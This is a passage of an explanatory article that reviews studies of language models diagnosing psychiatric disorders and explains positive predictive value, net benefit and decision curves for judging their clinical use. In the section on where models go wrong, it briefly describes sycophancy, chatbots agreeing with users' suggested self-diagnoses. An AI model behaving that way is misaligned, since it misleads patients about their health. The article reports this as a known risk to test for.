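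Only one of the 106 cases had no diagnosis, and every model gave that patient at least one. The prompt may have contributed to this error, because it described each case as a patient "with one or more psychiatric DSM-5-TR diagnoses". One case is too few to estimate how often a model would diagnose a healthy person.

Sarma and colleagues also tested for memorisation by giving each model the start of a case and asking for the next sentences exactly as published. No model reproduced a single sentence, which suggests the models had not memorised the cases word for word. But they could still have learned the answers from lecture notes or online discussions of the same cases.

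Rules written by experts can also reduce over-diagnosis. In an earlier study, *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance*, Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) turned the decision trees in a DSM handbook into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a symptom had lasted long enough. The model answered the questions, and its answers determined the path down the tree to a diagnosis. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* that GPT-4o, the best of the three models, had a sensitivity of about 77% and a positive predictive value of about 40% without the rules, so more of its diagnoses were wrong than right. With the rules, sensitivity fell to 71% and positive predictive value rose to 65%. The researchers first had to reword some questions because the models confused drug use with the side effects of medicines.

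O3-pro did better than that without any decision tree, although the two studies used different sets of cases. Later models may therefore already have some of the ability that the rules added to the 2024 models. Sarma told Dolan that diagnosing written cases is much easier than diagnosing real patients, and that real-world performance would probably be much worse.

The scoring rule can also make a model look better. *Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot (“CapyEngine”) for Mental Disorders* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and three clinicians on 35 questions from medical and psychology licensing exams. ChatGPT-4o beat the clinicians when a correct answer anywhere in a list of ten counted. When only its top choice counted, its accuracy dropped by 69 percentage points, and the clinicians did as well or slightly better. A list of ten possible disorders may help a clinician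 who has overlooked something, but it would be of little use to a patient.

### Hospital records

Records of real patients are a harder test, and developers are much less likely to have trained their models on them. *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.0, GPT-3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus on the admission notes of 9,923 inpatients at six psychiatric centres in China. The researchers deleted the admission diagnosis and asked each model for the most likely diagnosis. Pairs of psychiatrists, who did not know which model had written each answer, compared it with the diagnosis at discharge.

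GPT-4.0 did best, matching the exact diagnosis in 71.7% of patients. Its accuracy was highest in patients aged 60 or over, at up to 79.5%, and lower in adolescents. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the six centres, which is encouraging given the results for brain scans.

These notes still contain the work of a psychiatrist, who had examined the patient, described the patient's mood, thinking and insight in a standard format, and probably had a diagnosis in mind. Deleting the name of the diagnosis does not remove its influence on which symptoms the doctor wrote down. The researchers also excluded 2,896 of the 12,819 original records because they were incomplete or the diagnosis was unclear. Patients with unclear diagnoses are among those for whom a doctor would most want a second opinion. Because everyone in the study had been admitted to hospital, it could not test whether the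 models recognise people who are well.

Models are much better at identifying the broad category of a disorder than the specific disorder. In *MentalSeek-Dx* (2026), a test of 18 models on real-world psychiatric diagnosis, Qwen3-Max chose the right category for 83% of cases and the right disorder for 53%. ClinicalGPT-R1, which had extra medical training, chose the right category for 36% of cases, compared with 47% for the general model it was based on.

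### Transcripts of acted interviews

An interview transcript is closer to what a clinician hears, because nobody has yet sorted the patient's words into symptoms. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026) compared ten models with 108 clinicians from three German hospitals. A trained simulator played the patient in the interviews, acting out one case each of depression, mania and schizophrenia.

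The task was to rate 100 symptoms as present, absent or not assessable, using a system common in German-speaking psychiatry. Three trainers in that system agreed on the correct ratings. The clinicians watched the videos, while the models had only the transcripts. The table gives the share of symptoms that the clinicians rated correctly on average, and the share for GPT-5.1, which the researchers chose as the best model.

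| Interview | Clinicians | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1, without symptoms that need observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 79% | 81% | 85% |
| Mania | 68% | 76% | 81% |
| Schizophrenia | 58% | 60% | 66% |

Across the three interviews, GPT-5.1 scored 72% and the average clinician 68%. The difference was not statistically significant in any single interview after correction for multiple comparisons. *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI’s Potential in Psychopathological Assessment*, the announcement from the Central Institute of Mental Health in Mannheim, which led the work, stresses that these figures concern single symptoms and do not measure diagnostic accuracy.

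The comparison favours the model in two ways. Lenz and colleagues picked GPT-5.1 from ten models by its results on the same three interviews. They gave it three attempts at each rating and took the majority answer, while each clinician had one attempt. The clinicians' most common answer was wrong on 69 of the 300 ratings and GPT-5.1 was wrong on 84, so a vote among clinicians would have beaten the model, although it would be impractical for a clinic to gather forty people for each patient. Most of the clinicians were early in their careers, with a median of three years in psychiatry.

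When they erred, clinicians tended to mark a symptom as present or absent when the interview did not contain enough information to tell, while GPT-5.1 more often marked an absent symptom as not assessable. On the nine symptoms that require watching the patient, such as restlessness or a blunted expression, GPT-5.1 chose "not assessable" in 17 of 27 ratings, which is sensible for a rater working from transcripts.

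Lenz and colleagues then simulated using the model to settle disagreements between pairs of clinicians, who disagreed on about 36% of ratings. Letting GPT-5.1 decide these ratings was more accurate than picking one of the two clinicians' ratings at random, by 27 percentage points for depression, 25 for mania and 11 for schizophrenia. Letting a board-certified psychiatrist decide improved accuracy by 21, 22 and 18 points, respectively. In a real clinic, the model's advice might also lead clinicians to change correct ratings, since people can rely too heavily on such advice.

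### Transcripts of real interviews

*Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026) used 678 transcripts from 373 real research participants, most of whom a specialist team had judged to be at high risk of psychosis. People at high risk have mild or brief psychotic symptoms, such as occasionally hearing a voice and doubting that it is real. Identifying such a person takes a trained interviewer up to two hours.

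Eleven models, all able to run on a hospital's own computers, read the first 30 minutes of each interview and rated up to 15 types of symptom for severity and frequency. A fixed rule then used the ratings to classify each visit as high risk or not. Llama-3.3-70B did best, with an accuracy of 80%, a sensitivity of 93%, a specificity of 58% and a balanced accuracy of 76%. These figures imply that about 63% of the visits counted as high risk, so answering "high risk" every time would have been 63% accurate. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the smallest models, flagged almost everyone as high risk, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 5%.

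Two experts examined the 15 ratings that differed most from the researchers' ratings. In about half of them, the model had treated an unusual but normal experience, such as mistrust after being badly treated, as a symptom. The experts also checked a tenth of the written summaries and found that 2.7% of those contained a made-up detail that affected the score. Typically the model had described a symptom as distressing, borrowing the phrase from its scoring instructions, when the participant had not mentioned distress.

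Sensitivity varied a good deal between research sites. At Hartford it was 38 percentage points lower than at Melbourne, the largest site, although the interval around that difference runs from 11 to 66 points. The model also did only part of the diagnostic work, since a trained interviewer had asked the questions.

*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026), a second study of real people, gave the models much less information about symptoms. It used 555 interviews in which people described recent stressful experiences and how they had coped, and the interviewers did not ask about psychiatric symptoms. Five models answered yes or no for each condition. The labels came from a separate SCID interview with each participant, so they were not based on the text the models read.

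| Condition | Share of people with it | Best model's accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder | 27% | 72% (GPT-4.1 Mini) | 73% |
| Major depression | 15% | 86% (GPT-4.1 Mini) | 85% |
| PTSD | 23% | 81% (GPT-4.1 Mini) | 77% |
| Any current disorder | 52% | 65% (LLaMA 3 and GPT-5 Mini) | 52% |

The best model did better than always giving the more common answer by more than about one percentage point only for PTSD and for any current disorder. The models had learned something, since their answers correlated with the labels at 0.16 to 0.38, but that is too weak for screening. The correlation is probably weak both because a conversation about stress reveals little and because of the limits of the models, most of which were small, cheap versions.

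### Video

A transcript leaves out the patient's face, posture and tone of voice, which a psychiatrist notes in a mental state examination. Models that accept video might recover some of this. *Scientists Compared the Work of AI and Psychiatrists in Assessing Mental State* (Bayushkina, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Texas in Houston and Yale University. They gave a model videos of standardised patients, people trained to act out an illness, and compared its ratings of ten aspects of mental state with psychiatrists' ratings.

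Videos of actors playing patients allow a well-controlled test because the researchers know what each actor is meant to portray. But actors learn to make the signs of illness visible, whereas a real patient may conceal a delusion or have a stiff face because of medication rather than illness. Close agreement between a model and psychiatrists on these videos would justify testing the model on real patients, but would not predict the result.

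### Life stories

Life stories also come from real patients, but they are longer and less organised than clinical interviews. In *Patterns vs. Patients*, Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models and six mental health professionals the transcripts of seven Polish life-story interviews, each 50 to 70 minutes long. Three interviewees had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable emotions and relationships, three had narcissistic personality disorder, and one was healthy. Four clinicians had confirmed each patient's diagnosis. Neither the models nor the professionals received a list of disorders to choose from, and each model read every story three times.

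Overall scores combined the diagnosis with a rating of severity. The two Gemini Pro models averaged 65% and the professionals 44%. This gap is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because only seven people were assessed and the Gemini models were the best of 16 models tested on those same seven. The professionals also had to work from text alone, and they agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance (kappa 0.11).

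On the diagnosis alone, the professionals averaged 51%, and 12 of the 16 models scored exactly 57%, or four people out of seven. A model would get that score by correctly diagnosing the three borderline patients and the healthy person but missing all three narcissistic patients, and the models' errors mostly fit this pattern. The models identified 98% of the borderline cases but only 3.5% of the narcissistic ones, while the professionals identified 67% and 33%. Drożdż and colleagues suggest that the models may avoid "narcissism" because the word sounds judgmental. The models still wrote long, confident explanations, while the professionals were brief and cautious.

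### A tool that conducts the interview

In all of these studies, a person had already asked the questions. In *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health*, Sikström, Boehme and colleagues (2025) tested a tool from the company Talk To Alba that asks them itself. The tool, which ran on GPT-4 Turbo, began with open questions, formed a provisional diagnosis, went through the DSM criteria one at a time, and then estimated the likelihood of each of nine disorders. The researchers recruited 303 people online, 248 of whom said that a clinician had diagnosed them with a disorder, and compared the tool with standard questionnaires.

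Neuroscience News' *AI Interviews Outperform Standard Mental Health Rating Scales*, based on a press release from Lund University, reports that the tool beat the questionnaires on eight of nine disorders. It also reports that Sverker Sikström, who led the research, founded the company, and that clinics in Sweden and abroad already use the product. As founder, he has a financial interest in a good result, so the study's details need more checking than usual.

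The results do not support the headline. The published table shows closer agreement with the participants' diagnoses for six disorders, equal agreement for two and worse agreement for anxiety. According to one passage, no difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the table and a later passage show clear advantages for some disorders, including autism and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD).

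The kappas in the paper also look too high. For OCD, which 32 people reported, the table lists a sensitivity of 89%, a specificity of 88% and a kappa of 0.89. If these figures describe the same 303 people, the tool flagged about 28 people with OCD and about 33 without it. The kappa would then be about 0.55, and fewer than half of those flagged would have the disorder. The tool's specificity for depression was 45%, so it flagged more than half of the people who did not report that diagnosis. The PHQ-9 questionnaire had a specificity of 43%.

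The labels were self-reported, and Sikström and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have told the tool their diagnosis. That would be the same shortcut as in the DAIC-WOZ interviews, where models learned to find people who had already said they were depressed. In the study, 57% of participants rated the tool very or extremely empathic. *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum*, a review of technology in autism care, concludes that the results are early and need independent replication.

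### Where the models go wrong

Language models can miss illness in people who are coping. The Kent State University researchers who used the 555 interviews about stress also ran a keyword search on GPT-4.1 Mini's explanations. When the model wrongly cleared someone with PTSD or an anxiety disorder, its explanation often listed the person's symptoms and then mentioned that they were working, coping or had supportive friends. Models should give some weight to functioning, because most DSM diagnoses require distress or impairment, but these people had met the criteria in a full structured interview. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so a better test would be to add a sentence about a steady job to a transcript and check whether the answer changes.

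The models overdiagnosed on some tasks and missed disorders on others. The psychosis-risk models classified ordinary experiences as signs of illness, and the casebook models diagnosed extra disorders, while GPT-4o wrongly described people with personality disorders as healthy in 10 of its answers on the life stories. A general instruction to be more or less cautious would therefore improve results on some tasks and worsen them on others.

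Small changes to the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Lenz and colleagues ran every model with and without the official definitions of the symptoms. Adding the definitions raised GPT-5.1's score from 70% to 72% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 40% to 54%, but lowered Qwen3-Next's from 66% to 53%. GPT-OSS-20B therefore ranked well below Qwen3-Next without the definitions and slightly above it with them. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) reports inconsistent decisions in assessments of neurodevelopmental disorders, the group that includes autism and ADHD.

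Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, a fault called sycophancy, which Sarma and colleagues list among the known risks. It matters most for people who diagnose themselves, because a question like "Is this ADHD?" already suggests a diagnosis. Sycophancy could also have raised the Alba tool's score if participants mentioned their diagnoses and the model agreed with them.

When information is missing, a clinician asks another question. Most tests give the model a complete case, so they cannot measure whether it would do the same. *MentalBench* (2026), which covers 23 disorders, included cases with incomplete information, and on these the models' accuracy fell sharply for ADHD and the schizophrenia group. The models also confused disorders that combine low mood with psychosis, which a clinician distinguishes by asking whether the mood and psychotic symptoms occur at the same time. In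 *MentalHospital* (2026), which simulates whole psychiatric encounters, models were weakest at assessing the patient's mental state.

Evidence on racial bias is mixed. In the psychosis-risk study, Llama-3.3-70B's sensitivity differed by at most 8 percentage points between white participants and each other ethnic group, but some groups were so small that the true gap could be far larger. In the Kent State interviews, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on anxiety was 69% for white participants and 56% for everyone else, while GPT-4.1 Mini scored 71% for both. Such gaps can arise because a disorder is more common in one group. Researchers can isolate the model's bias by giving it the same case several times and changing only the patient's stated race, or a detail that implies it. They should compare the suggested treatments as well as the diagnoses, because a model could name the same disorder for two patients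 and recommend worse care for one.

### A test procedure

A hospital or a regulator could test a language model in these steps:

1. **Fix what is being tested.** Record the exact model version, the full wording of the request, the temperature and the date. Choose the wording on one set of cases and report the score on another, as with any other tuning.

2. **Use unpublished cases.** Transcripts or notes from new patients are best, with a diagnosis from a structured interview that the model has not seen. If the cases must come from a book, ask the model to continue them word for word, but treat a pass as weak reassurance.

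3. **Include people with no disorder.** Some should be healthy, and others distressed for ordinary reasons such as a bereavement. About 100 such people are enough for a rough estimate. If the model wrongly diagnoses 20 of them, the 95% interval for its error rate runs from 13% to 29%.

4. **Run every case several times, and reword the request.** Suppose a model's yes-or-no answers are right 70% of the time. It might always be right about 70 patients in 100 and always wrong about the other 30. Or it might be right 70% of the time about each patient, in which case two runs on the same patient would disagree 42% of the time. A majority vote over five runs would raise accuracy to 84% in the second case and leave it at 70% in the first. Some of the rewordings should suggest a wrong diagnosis, to measure sycophancy.

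5. **Let the model decline to answer or ask for more.** Report how often it does so along with its accuracy. A model that answers 70 cases out of 100 and gets 63 right is correct in 90% of its answers, but it has helped with only 63 patients. Removing a key fact from some cases shows whether the model notices.

6. **Give clinicians the same material.** They should have the same transcripts, the same right to decline and the same scoring. A separate group can work as they normally would, with the patient in the room, because a model that beats psychiatrists at reading transcripts may still do worse than a psychiatrist who meets the patient.

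7. **Test again after every update, on the same cases, and keep those cases private.** An average can hide large changes. Suppose the old version was right about 240 of 300 patients and the new one is right about 243. If both were right about 210, the update fixed 33 errors and introduced 30 new ones. The accuracy has barely moved, from 80% to 81%, but one patient in ten now gets a wrong answer where the old version gave a correct one.

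## When an accurate model is useful to a patient

A person flagged by a model wants to know how likely they are to have the disorder. This probability is the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on how common the disorder is among the people tested. Sensitivity and specificity do not give this probability, because they describe how the model performs on people whose diagnosis is already known.

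### One model in three places

The table follows a model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity as it tests 1,000 people in each of three places.

| Who takes the test | Have the disorder | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A study with equal groups | 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| A general practice, one in ten ill | 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| The public, one in a hundred ill | 10 | 8 | 198 | 4% |

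In every setting, the model wrongly flags a fifth of the people without the disorder and correctly flags four fifths of the people with it. When the disorder is rare, nearly everyone tested does not have it, so the wrong flags outnumber the correct ones. For 80% of flags to be correct in the general practice, the model could wrongly flag only 20 of the 900 people without the disorder, which requires a specificity of about 98%. Many diagnostic studies recruit equal numbers of people with and without the disorder, so the positive predictive values they report apply to almost no clinic.

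A tool with a low value can still be useful. Whether 31% is good enough depends on what happens to the people it flags.

### How sure to be before acting

Suppose that acting on someone who has the disorder does an amount of good B, and acting on someone who does not have it does an amount of harm H. If the chance that a person has the disorder is p, acting is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p/(1 − p) > H/B

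The threshold probability is the value of p at which the two sides are equal. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) illustrates it with prostate biopsies. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. The odds are 1 to 9, so this doctor regards missing a cancer as nine times worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy.

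In psychiatry the action might be a 90-minute diagnostic interview, which does little harm. A clinic willing to do ten interviews to find one depressed person also has a threshold of 10%. Most doctors would want to be much more certain before prescribing an antipsychotic drug, which can cause weight gain and movement problems. A model can therefore be good enough to choose people for interviews but not nearly good enough to choose them for medication.

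The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth taking only if a patient's risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%. By the same reasoning, a clinic where flagged patients wait a year for therapy should set a higher threshold than one that can treat them next week.

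### Net benefit

Net benefit puts correct and incorrect flags on one scale:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, n the number of people tested and p the threshold probability. In the general practice, the model finds 80 of the 100 people with the disorder and misses 20. It wrongly flags 180 of the other 900 and clears 720. At a threshold of 20%, the odds p/(1 − p) are 0.25, so the net benefit is 0.08 − 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.035. This is the same net benefit as finding 35 people with the disorder in every 1,000 tested and flagging nobody by mistake.

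To be useful, the model has to score higher than both acting on nobody and acting on everybody. Acting on nobody always scores 0, and acting on everybody scores 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.125, so the model is better than either at this threshold. At a threshold of 40%, the model scores 0.08 − 0.18 × 0.67 = −0.04, which is worse than acting on nobody, so a clinic using that threshold would help its patients more by ignoring the model.

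A person the model flags has a 31% chance of having the disorder. Of the 740 people it clears, 20 (2.7%) have it. A doctor who treats patients whose risk is at least 20% will treat the flagged people but not the others. If the doctor's threshold is 40%, even the flagged people should not be treated, and if it is 2%, even the cleared people should be. The model therefore helps only if the threshold is between about 2.7% and 31%. The upper limit is the positive predictive value, and the lower limit is one minus the negative predictive value (the share of cleared people who are well).

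These limits apply to one cut-off. The first section described a stricter cut-off for the same kind of model, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. The table shows the net benefit of both cut-offs in the general practice.

| Threshold | Act on everybody | Usual cut-off | Strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.082 | 0.076 | 0.059 |
| 10% | 0.000 | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| 20% | −0.125 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
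| 40% | −0.500 | −0.040 | 0.030 |

With the strict cut-off, the model is useful to the doctor who acts when a patient's risk is 40%. If a model's predicted risks are well calibrated, the doctor can act on every patient whose predicted risk is above the threshold.

A model with a good AUC can do harm if its predicted risks are inaccurate. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing every predicted risk by ten. The AUC stays the same, but a man with a 40% risk of dangerous cancer is told it is 4% and turns down a biopsy.

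Psychiatric models often overestimate risk. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 167 models that forecast these outcomes. For 41 of them, the developers had artificially evened out the numbers of people with and without the outcome, which inflates predicted risks, and they adjusted only one of these models back to the true rate.

### Decision curves in published studies

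A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with separate lines for using the model, acting on everybody and acting on nobody. A model is worth using if its line is highest across the thresholds that reasonable doctors and patients might choose. In their prostate example, Vickers and colleagues plot thresholds only up to 20%, because no reasonable person would require a higher risk than that before a biopsy.

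Seyedsalehi and colleagues found decision curves for only seven of the 167 psychiatric models, from two research teams. Both teams used the curve to pick a threshold, but they should have set a reasonable range of thresholds beforehand, based on the relative harms of false positives and false negatives. For 41% of the models and external tests, the reviewers could not tell when in a patient's care the model was meant to be used.

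Almost any model's net benefit is highest at low thresholds, because false positives count least there, and acting on everybody does nearly as well. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (2025) reports this pattern for its model and suggests that the model may be especially valuable for finding people at risk early, but the pattern alone doesn't support that.

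*Development and temporal validation of a screening-based prediction model for suicidal ideation* (2026) reports a positive net benefit for university students at a threshold of about 13%. The researchers chose that threshold with the Youden index, which maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity regardless of how much harm each kind of error does. In a well-calibrated model, this threshold falls close to the prevalence, where any model better than chance has a positive net benefit. The result is therefore weak evidence that counselling services should use the model.

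Recruiting equal numbers of people with and without the disorder also distorts the decision curve. In such a study, the model with 80% sensitivity and specificity has a net benefit of 0.33 at a threshold of 40%, and it appears to help at any threshold from 20% to 80%. In the general practice, it does harm at the 40% threshold. A decision curve is informative only if the sample has the same prevalence as the clinic or the researchers have corrected for the difference.

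Net benefit also helps explain a dispute over suicide prevention in England. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes clinical guidelines, advises against using risk tools to predict who will harm themselves again. Some experts would rather offer psychological therapy to everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm. This strategy of treating everyone is best if therapy is safe, repetition is common and there are enough therapists. Supporters of the models reply that there are too few therapists, and that clinicians already ration care using their own judgement. Seyedsalehi and colleagues lean towards the supporters. They found five models that held up in external tests, and they note that the institute's evidence review of such tools included only two studies.

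### Nine questions on paper

Clinics can already screen for depression without a new model by using the PHQ-9, which is free and takes a few minutes. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* summarises a meta-analysis of about 44,500 people in which a score of 10 or more had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%. The reference standard was a semi-structured interview, in which the interviewer can ask follow-up questions.

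In the general practice, a PHQ-9 with that accuracy would find 88 of the 100 depressed people and wrongly flag 126 others. Its positive predictive value would be 41%, and its net benefit at a threshold of 20% would be 0.057, compared with 0.035 for the model. The questionnaire was less accurate when judged against fully structured interviews, with sensitivities of 67% to 75% and specificities of 86% to 88%. Even at the lowest of those sensitivities and specificities, its net benefit would match the model's.

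Four questions may be enough to screen for depression. *Personalized PHQ-9 test length using probability density estimation* describes a shortened version of the PHQ-9 questionnaire that researchers developed with data from 7,850 people in 20 studies. It had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 84%, compared with 76% and 87% for all nine questions in the same data. A neural network that analysed someone's voice, brain scans or phone data with 80% sensitivity and specificity would do slightly worse overall than these four questions.

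Many studies could not test whether their model beats a questionnaire, because they took the labels from the questionnaire. Of 201 studies of language models reviewed in *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (2026), 30 mentioned the PHQ, and some of the studies that used questionnaires took people's own scores as the labels. In *Demographics and text predictors of PHQ-2-measured depression using machine learning*, Maxey, Spitzer and colleagues (2026) used survey data from 605,877 American adults to predict the result of a two-question questionnaire. Such a model could be useful for people who never answered the questions, for instance in estimating rates of depression from existing data, but it would be of little use to a clinic that can ask the questions.

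A model can still add to a questionnaire if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the clinic gives everyone the PHQ-9 and runs the model only on the 214 people it flags. If the mistakes were unrelated, the model would also flag 70 of the 88 depressed people and only 25 of the 126 others, raising the positive predictive value from 41% to 74%. At a threshold of 40%, the net benefit would rise from 0.004 to 0.054. If the model mainly detected complaints that people had already reported on the form, it would add almost nothing. Developers should report how much the model improves on the questionnaire as well as how accurate it is alone.

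### What the clinician already knows

Doctors rarely test people at random. If a doctor tests only patients who seem low, perhaps 40% of them are depressed. With the same sensitivity and specificity, a flag then means a 73% chance of depression, and a clear result still leaves a 14% chance. The chance after a flag is higher than in the general practice because the doctor's selection had already raised it to 40% before the test.

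If a model detects depression from slow speech and a flat voice, it would probably be less accurate in patients whom a doctor chose partly because they spoke that way, since those without depression would sound depressed too. A fair test uses patients whom doctors are unsure about and measures how often the model's result leads to a better decision. If the doctor would refer a patient whatever the result, the model is of no use to that patient, however accurate it is.

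Doing nothing is also a serious alternative, because some mild depression lifts without treatment. When a model detects such a case early, a recovery that would have happened anyway is attributed to the model. Net benefit doesn't reveal this, because it counts each true positive as a success and accounts for the effect of treatment only through the choice of threshold.

### When the name of the disorder changes little

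Accuracy also matters less when two possible diagnoses lead to the same treatment. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, the most common antidepressants, are also used for anxiety disorders. Cariprazine is approved in the United States for depression, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, according to *Cariprazine as a transdiagnostic treatment for symptoms of depression across different disorders* (2026), a paper by researchers at the drug's manufacturer. The psychiatrist Mark Zimmerman argued that treatments work for so many disorders that "the need for precise diagnosis is often unnecessary" (Medical Xpress, 2015).

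In *What do clinicians treat*, Waszczuk, Zimmerman and colleagues (2017) later tested how far prescriptions follow diagnoses. They interviewed 318 outpatients and compared two ways of explaining which medicines they took: DSM diagnoses from a structured interview, and scores on 31 groups of symptoms, such as insomnia or loss of pleasure. Adding the symptoms to the diagnoses raised the AUC by 0.14 on average, while adding the diagnoses to the symptoms raised it by 0.04. A PTSD diagnosis was not significantly linked to any class of drug, although individual PTSD symptoms were.

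The size of that gap is doubtful, because the researchers do not describe testing their regressions on new patients, and 31 symptom scores can overfit more easily than a short list of diagnoses. The study also shows what doctors prescribed, which may not be what worked. Symptom scores also predicted recovery better than DSM diagnoses among American veterans, according to Epocrates' *Symptom-based model bests DSM on recovery prediction* (2026). In *Context v. algorithm* (2023), four symptom scores did much better than DSM diagnoses at predicting who would need and use care.

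Trials of psychotherapy provide better evidence, because they measure whether patients improve. *Transdiagnostic treatment of depression and anxiety* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2023) combined 45 randomised trials with 5,530 people who had depression, anxiety or both. The trials compared a therapy shared across these diagnoses with a control condition such as a waiting list. After treatment, the therapy groups were better off by about half a standard deviation, or roughly one extra patient with a large improvement for every six treated. The benefit was no longer significant after a year, although few trials lasted that long.

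In 31 of the 45 trials, people qualified by questionnaire score, without a diagnostic interview. A model that distinguished depression from anxiety would therefore add little for this kind of therapy. The trials do not show that the shared therapy is as good as one designed for a single disorder, because Cuijpers and colleagues included only comparisons with control groups.

In the general practice, the model correctly flags 80 people in 1,000. If all 80 received such a therapy, the same figures imply that about 14 would improve a great deal because of it.

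The diagnosis sometimes matters a great deal for treatment. In the study of outpatients, the strongest link between a diagnosis and a drug was between bipolar disorder and mood stabilisers. People with bipolar disorder often seek help while depressed, and an antidepressant taken on its own can trigger mania in some of them. A model that flagged depressed patients who might have bipolar disorder could be useful even if most of its flags were wrong, because the next step is only to ask those patients more carefully about past mania.

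### Why accurate findings did not become tests

Researchers have reported biological differences between patients and healthy people for decades. In *Why has it taken so long for biological psychiatry to develop clinical tests…* (2012), Shitij Kapur, Anthony Phillips and Thomas Insel, who then directed the US National Institute of Mental Health, gave four reasons why so few had led to tests:

- Psychiatry has no biological reference standard against which to check a test.
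- Many findings are statistically significant but barely separate patients from healthy people.
- Researchers repeat each other's studies only approximately, so a new result neither confirms nor refutes the old one.
- Most studies compare typical patients with healthy volunteers.

Net benefit shows how much small differences between groups limit a measurement's usefulness. The first section's example was a brain measurement whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. With a cut-off halfway between the averages, its sensitivity and specificity are both 54%. In the general practice, a flag would raise a person's risk of the disorder from 10% to 11.5%, and a clear result would lower it to 8.6%. The measurement would be useful only to a doctor whose threshold fell between 8.6% and 11.5%.

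In 2012, Kapur and colleagues proposed that researchers stop looking for tests for DSM disorders and look instead for groups of patients who share some biology, whatever their diagnosis. Researchers would then follow these groups to see whether they fare differently or respond to different treatments. *From case-control averages to validated subgroups* (2026) gives almost the same advice about blood markers for schizophrenia and depression.

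Their complaint about healthy volunteers still holds. *Neuroimaging and neurophysiologic biomarkers for diagnosis and prognosis of depressive disorders* (Sowerby, Landsteiner and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, mapped 441 studies of brain scans and EEG published between 2010 and 2023. Of the 201 that tried to diagnose depression, 193 included healthy people, but only 32 included patients with bipolar disorder. More than half of all the studies had fewer than 100 participants. The reviewers concluded that using such tests in clinics is probably premature.

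C-reactive protein, the stress hormone cortisol and certain gene variants all looked promising as markers in early studies, but larger treatment trials did not confirm them, according to *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry* (Khalsa, Barch and colleagues, 2026). The paper is a September 2026 review by a task force of the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology, with members from universities, drug companies and the US drug regulator.

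Two recent drugs for Alzheimer's disease, lecanemab and donanemab, remove a protein called amyloid from the brain, and their US labels tell doctors to confirm that a patient has amyloid before starting treatment. The amyloid test is useful because its result decides whether the patient gets the drug. An equally accurate test for depression would have no such drug, so doctors would mostly learn from it what they could learn from an interview.

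### What a wrong answer costs

A false positive can lead to treatment that the person does not need. Antidepressants can cause sexual problems and withdrawal symptoms, and antipsychotics can cause lasting movement disorders. A wrong diagnosis can also affect how employers, relatives and life insurers treat someone, and it can lead doctors to miss another illness, as happened to the woman with lupus.

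A diagnosis may also change how people see themselves. In 2011 the British Psychological Society and a division of the American Psychological Association objected that drafts of the DSM-5 would turn normal responses to hard experiences into illnesses. More than 15,000 people endorsed an open letter raising this concern, according to Mental Health Europe's *International Group of Mental Health Professionals Demands a New Look* (2020). The endorsements show that many professionals share this worry, but they do not measure the harm. A model could add to the problem if it made labelling quick and cheap. For example, a clinic that now diagnoses 50 people a month might then flag 500.

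The size of the harm depends on the next step. Suppose a clinician interviews all 260 people whom the model flagged in the general practice, and the interview correctly classifies 90% of people with the disorder and 90% of those without it. The clinician would then diagnose 72 people correctly and 18 wrongly. This assumes that the clinician's mistakes are independent of the model's. A clinician who knows that the model flagged these people may look for signs that confirm the disorder, and would then wrongly diagnose more than 18.

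False reassurance gets less attention because it goes unseen. The 20 depressed people whom the model clears may stop asking for help, and their doctor may stop looking. A negative result is least reliable for people with the most obvious symptoms. If a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of being depressed, a clear result from this model still leaves a 20% chance. Some tools miss nearly everyone by design. The Danish records model that Hansen and colleagues tested missed about nine in ten of the visits it was meant to flag, so not being flagged by it means very little.

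Some tools reduce both kinds of mistake by not giving every patient a result. Canvas Dx, an American device that helps doctors diagnose autism, gives no result when its information is inconclusive. Those patients still need someone to assess them.

### Where there is no clinician

The best argument for an imperfect tool is that many people will otherwise get no assessment at all. Where there is one mental health worker for tens of thousands of people, the proper comparison for a model is with what people get now, not with a psychiatrist.

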